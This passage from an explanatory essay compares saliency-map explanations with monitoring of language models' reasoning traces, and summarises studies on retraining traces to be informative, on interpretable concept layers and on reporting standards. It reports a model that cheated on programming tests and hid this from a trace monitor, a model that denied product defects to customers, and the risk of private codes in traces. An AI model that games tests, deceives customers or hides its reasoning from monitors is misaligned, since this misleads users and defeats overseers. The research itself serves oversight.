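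The counterpart for traces is to sample many of them from the same prompt, which reduces the risk of judging a model by one unusual trace. Bakker and Anwar had a language model judge how easy traces were to monitor, on a scale from 0 to 4. One model's traces averaged 3.48, but the lowest-rated of four traces per question averaged 3.14. Some of that gap would appear even if the traces were equally easy to monitor, because the judge's ratings vary too.

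Averaging can't restore information that every trace leaves out. When Qwen3-8B diagnosed thyroid patients, its reasoning traces almost never used the patient's sex, so a hundred samples would mostly repeat the omission. Each extra trace also comes from a different run. SmoothGrad's noisy copies of an image all help describe the network near that image, but if an agent has just deleted a file, another sampled trace shows only what the agent might have done instead. Sampling is therefore better for measuring a model's tendencies before deployment than for explaining a particular action.

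### Training for stable explanations

Adversarial training is a standard way to make a classifier's labels robust. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to an image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to label the altered image correctly. Levine and colleagues observed that this training did not make saliency maps robust. It rewards a stable label, and a map can change while the label stays the same. Tan and Tian's proof that robust models have more robust explanations doesn't contradict that observation, because a map can become more robust and still be easy to attack.

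Levine and colleagues also describe a guarantee for the plain gradient, which other researchers developed for piecewise linear networks. The gradient is constant within each linear piece, so it can't change until the input has moved at least as far as the nearest edge of its piece. For max at (1.00, 0.99), that distance is only about 0.007.

Training a model to write the same trace every time would be the literal counterpart, but a model can repeat a trace that it never uses. Bakker and Anwar train traces to be informative instead. For each prompt x, they sample n pairs of traces and outputs and calculate how likely the model is to write each output after each trace. The reward for trace tᵢ, which came with output yᵢ, is

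rᵢ = (1/|yᵢ|) · [log p(yᵢ | x, tᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(yᵢ | x, tₖ))]

where |yᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after each of three others. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be zero. On average, the bracketed part estimates the mutual information between trace and output, which Anwar and colleagues had shown to be necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

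Bakker and Anwar also cap the reward at the 75th percentile of each group, so the model can increase its reward only by improving the less informative traces. They penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, because it could otherwise earn a high reward with a private code, such as writing innocent traces before cheating and suspicious ones before honest work.

### What the training achieved

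In the main experiments, earlier training had already made the models' traces worse. In one, Bakker and Anwar rewarded gpt-oss-120b for short correct responses and then tried to undo the damage to its traces. The table gives the median length of its traces and their average rating on GPQA science questions and AIME mathematics problems.

| Model | GPQA tokens | GPQA rating | AIME tokens | AIME rating |
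|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 881 | 3.794 | 2,646 | 3.869 |
| After 100 steps of shortening | 367 | 3.617 | 1,583 | 3.734 |
| After 200 steps of shortening | 261 | 3.480 | 1,255 | 3.628 |
| After 200 steps, then retrained | 384 | 3.657 | 1,637 | 3.685 |

The retraining recovered 56% of the lost rating on GPQA and 24% on AIME while keeping most of the reduction in length. But it made the traces somewhat longer, and Guan and colleagues found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. After only 100 steps of shortening, the model's traces were about as long as the retrained model's, and their rating was slightly lower on GPQA and higher on AIME. Stopping the shortening earlier would therefore have worked about as well.

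Results were stronger for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming problems and hide the cheating from a monitor that read its traces. Its programs often passed the tests it could see but failed the full set.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Programs that pass every test | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating programs the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
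| Other programs the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Of every 100 programs, about 85 were undetected cheats before the retraining and about 17 afterwards. Most of that improvement came from the model cheating less, which the reward didn't require. Bakker and Anwar suggest that the model could already write open reasoning followed by correct code, and that this was easier to reach than openly described cheating. When they gave the original model traces from the retrained one, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% using its own, so the traces clearly affected the code.

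The penalty on changing what follows a trace lowered the monitor's detection rate. Without the penalty, the monitor caught 54.5% of the cheating programs, but it also flagged 20.1% of the others, and the model solved only 20.7% of the problems.

In another experiment, gpt-oss-120b had learned from invented documents to deny product defects to customers and to reason less openly about doing so. Retraining cut the share of real defects it denied from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that a monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. The recovery was incomplete, since the model had denied only 0.7% of defects before it was trained on the documents. The denial rate also varied widely between training runs.

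Bakker and Anwar also retrained a model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Two monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the response would be safe. Their balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, rose by 3 to 11 percentage points on three safety benchmarks.

### Whether this avoids the danger of optimisation pressure

This training still applies optimisation pressure, but in a safer direction than a penalty on bad thoughts. A model can avoid such a penalty by leaving the thought out, whereas here, leaving out something that would help predict the output lowers the reward. The reward also doesn't depend on a particular monitor that the model could learn to fool. *Learning to Be Monitored* takes a riskier approach by basing rewards partly on a fixed monitor's judgements, although it evaluates the trained models with three different monitors. Bakker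 and Anwar cite earlier work in which rewarding a monitor's accuracy brought only limited and inconsistent gains.

The danger remains because the reward depends on how well the model itself can predict the output from the trace, and it may be able to do so from text that people can't understand. The penalty discourages new codes by comparing the model with its starting point, so it would also help preserve any code the starting model already used.

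The reward also treats all information about the output alike. Revealing in the trace whether the program will be in Python or JavaScript raises the reward, just as revealing cheating does. Disclosing a motive that doesn't affect the output doesn't raise it.

Bakker and Anwar checked whether retraining gave the model with shortened traces more control over what it writes. After adjusting for length, they found that it followed instructions about its trace 6.1% of the time before retraining and 6.0% or 7.0% afterwards, depending on how strictly they limited changes. This is reassuring, though the test only covered explicit instructions. They leave open whether the gains would survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor, and whether the method works on naturally arising failures in stronger agents.

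### Building the explanation into the model

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can read directly. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also disputed that opaque models are usually more accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples was a short list of rules about age, sex and criminal record that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use.

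No short list of rules can write an essay. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore make only parts of a language model's computation readable. They define a faithful explanation by two conditions:

- **Agreement:** its scores must predict what happens when someone changes the things it scores.
- **Validity:** those changes must be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

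A gradient can fail on agreement because the slope at a point may not predict the effect of a large change. Deleting pixels fails on validity if the network has never seen images with grey holes. Madsen and colleagues say that reasoning traces fail on agreement because ordinary training doesn't tie the text to the computation. That is a good reason not to assume that traces are faithful, but particular traces can still have predictable effects, as the transplanted programming traces did.

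Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled its training text with them, and added a layer that splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score for each possible word is then a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Removing a concept's contribution at this layer changes the score by exactly that contribution, which satisfies agreement. Questions about the input can be tested by masking words. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so a masked input resembles its training data, which satisfies validity.

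Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the comparison can't isolate how much interpretability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept layer and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. The layer takes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters.

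The explanation is also less readable than the design suggests. Concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a score, but this includes unnamed concepts. Each score can draw on up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. Names can also mislead. If a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender, its contribution may be numerically exact while its label hides part of what it means. A reasoning trace written in a private code likewise hides its meaning from readers.

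Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable, and how it arrives at its concepts remains opaque. Knowing that a "software testing" concept raised a word's score wouldn't reveal a plan to cheat on the tests. Steerling-8B therefore doesn't replace a readable trace, and developers can't simply add its guarantees to a finished model. The two conditions are easier to transfer. Researchers who edit a trace can use sentences the model might have written, as Macar and colleagues did, and predict the effect before measuring it.

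### Checking each link in a claim

Researchers can check a saliency map before trusting it by running tests such as the randomisation test and the shift test. A claim about monitoring traces needs more than one such test because, depending on the claim, the trace has to reflect the model's computation, affect its answer or help a monitor. Li and colleagues, who ran the jury and professor-hint studies, propose a reporting standard that lists these three requirements separately.

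Under their standard, a researcher first states which property the claim concerns and where the evidence comes from: the model's internal activations, the raw trace, a processed version of the trace, or an explanation for users. The source matters because a summary can remove hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would need. The researcher then marks each link as supported by a test, unsupported by a test, or assumed.

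A conclusion is licensed if tests support every link it needs. It is conditionally licensed if at least one of those links is assumed and none is unsupported. In that case, the researcher has to say how someone could test the assumption. If any link it needs is unsupported, the conclusion is unlicensed.

Li and colleagues apply this to a university that wants to know when a tutoring assistant, DeepSeek-14B, gives in to a false claim by an authority.

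| Link | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model to trace | Unsupported | 73% of traces mentioned the professor, but tests of the activations didn't show that the traces reflect the computation |
| Trace to answer | Assumed | They had not edited the traces to see whether the answers changed |
| Trace and answer to monitor | Supported | GPT-5.4 classified all 22 cases correctly |

This evidence supports the university using the monitor to flag influenced answers in similar cases. It only conditionally supports treating the answers as based on the written reasoning, and it does not support presenting a trace to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

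The link marked as supported is weaker than that mark suggests, because GPT-5.4 was given the correct answers and a rule that ignored the traces did equally well. Li and colleagues disclose both facts and limit their conclusion to similar cases. A university without an answer key for students' questions would need another test.

The marks also give developers a reason to avoid testing, since they could get a better verdict by leaving a link untested. If a test is inconclusive, the link is marked unsupported, which rules out the conclusion. If the link is untested, the conclusion is still conditionally licensed. Requiring a test of every important link before deployment would remove that advantage.

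Even so, this remedy transfers well because it doesn't depend on traces resembling maps. A hospital could use the same form to separate the claim that a map reflects its classifier from the claim that the map helps doctors.

### Keeping the trace out of the reward

Ordinary training doesn't reward or penalise a classifier for its saliency map, so nobody had to protect maps from training. The developer of a reasoning model can choose to reward the final answer without ever rewarding or penalising the contents of the trace. OpenAI expects incriminating content to survive in traces under this condition. Baker and colleagues' experiments and Google's accidental penalty support the rule by showing what can happen when a developer breaks it.

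The rule doesn't fully isolate the trace, because penalising only the output can still change the trace, as it did in the toy environments. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduced two countermeasures, which gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than regular training. One way to limit the effect is to apply the output penalty only to the output's tokens when updating the model. This avoids directly reinforcing safe-looking traces, but habits could still spread through the weights that the trace and the output share.

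A reward can also damage a trace without depending on its wording. When Bakker and Anwar trained gpt-oss-120b to give shorter responses, they rewarded only correctness and length, yet the traces became harder to monitor. Developers who want to protect traces therefore need to be careful with rewards for brevity too, even though longer traces cost more to generate.

Leaving the trace alone during training doesn't ensure that it becomes more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that the gains in monitorability from rewarding correct answers depend strongly on the training data, including its diversity and whether it contains instruction-following tasks. Direct pressure on the trace doesn't always do harm, either. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, since models learned to hide their reasoning in some settings but stayed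 legible in others. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability during training whether or not they leave the trace alone.

Bakker and Anwar's method puts the trace back into the reward, although they present it as an addition to this protection. A developer could keep the trace out of the reward during the main training and add their method as a separate stage. Traces that look informative would then be weaker evidence that the model is naturally open, because training selected them for being informative. To judge the result, the developer would need checks not used in training, such as planted hints or hidden tests of the model's code.
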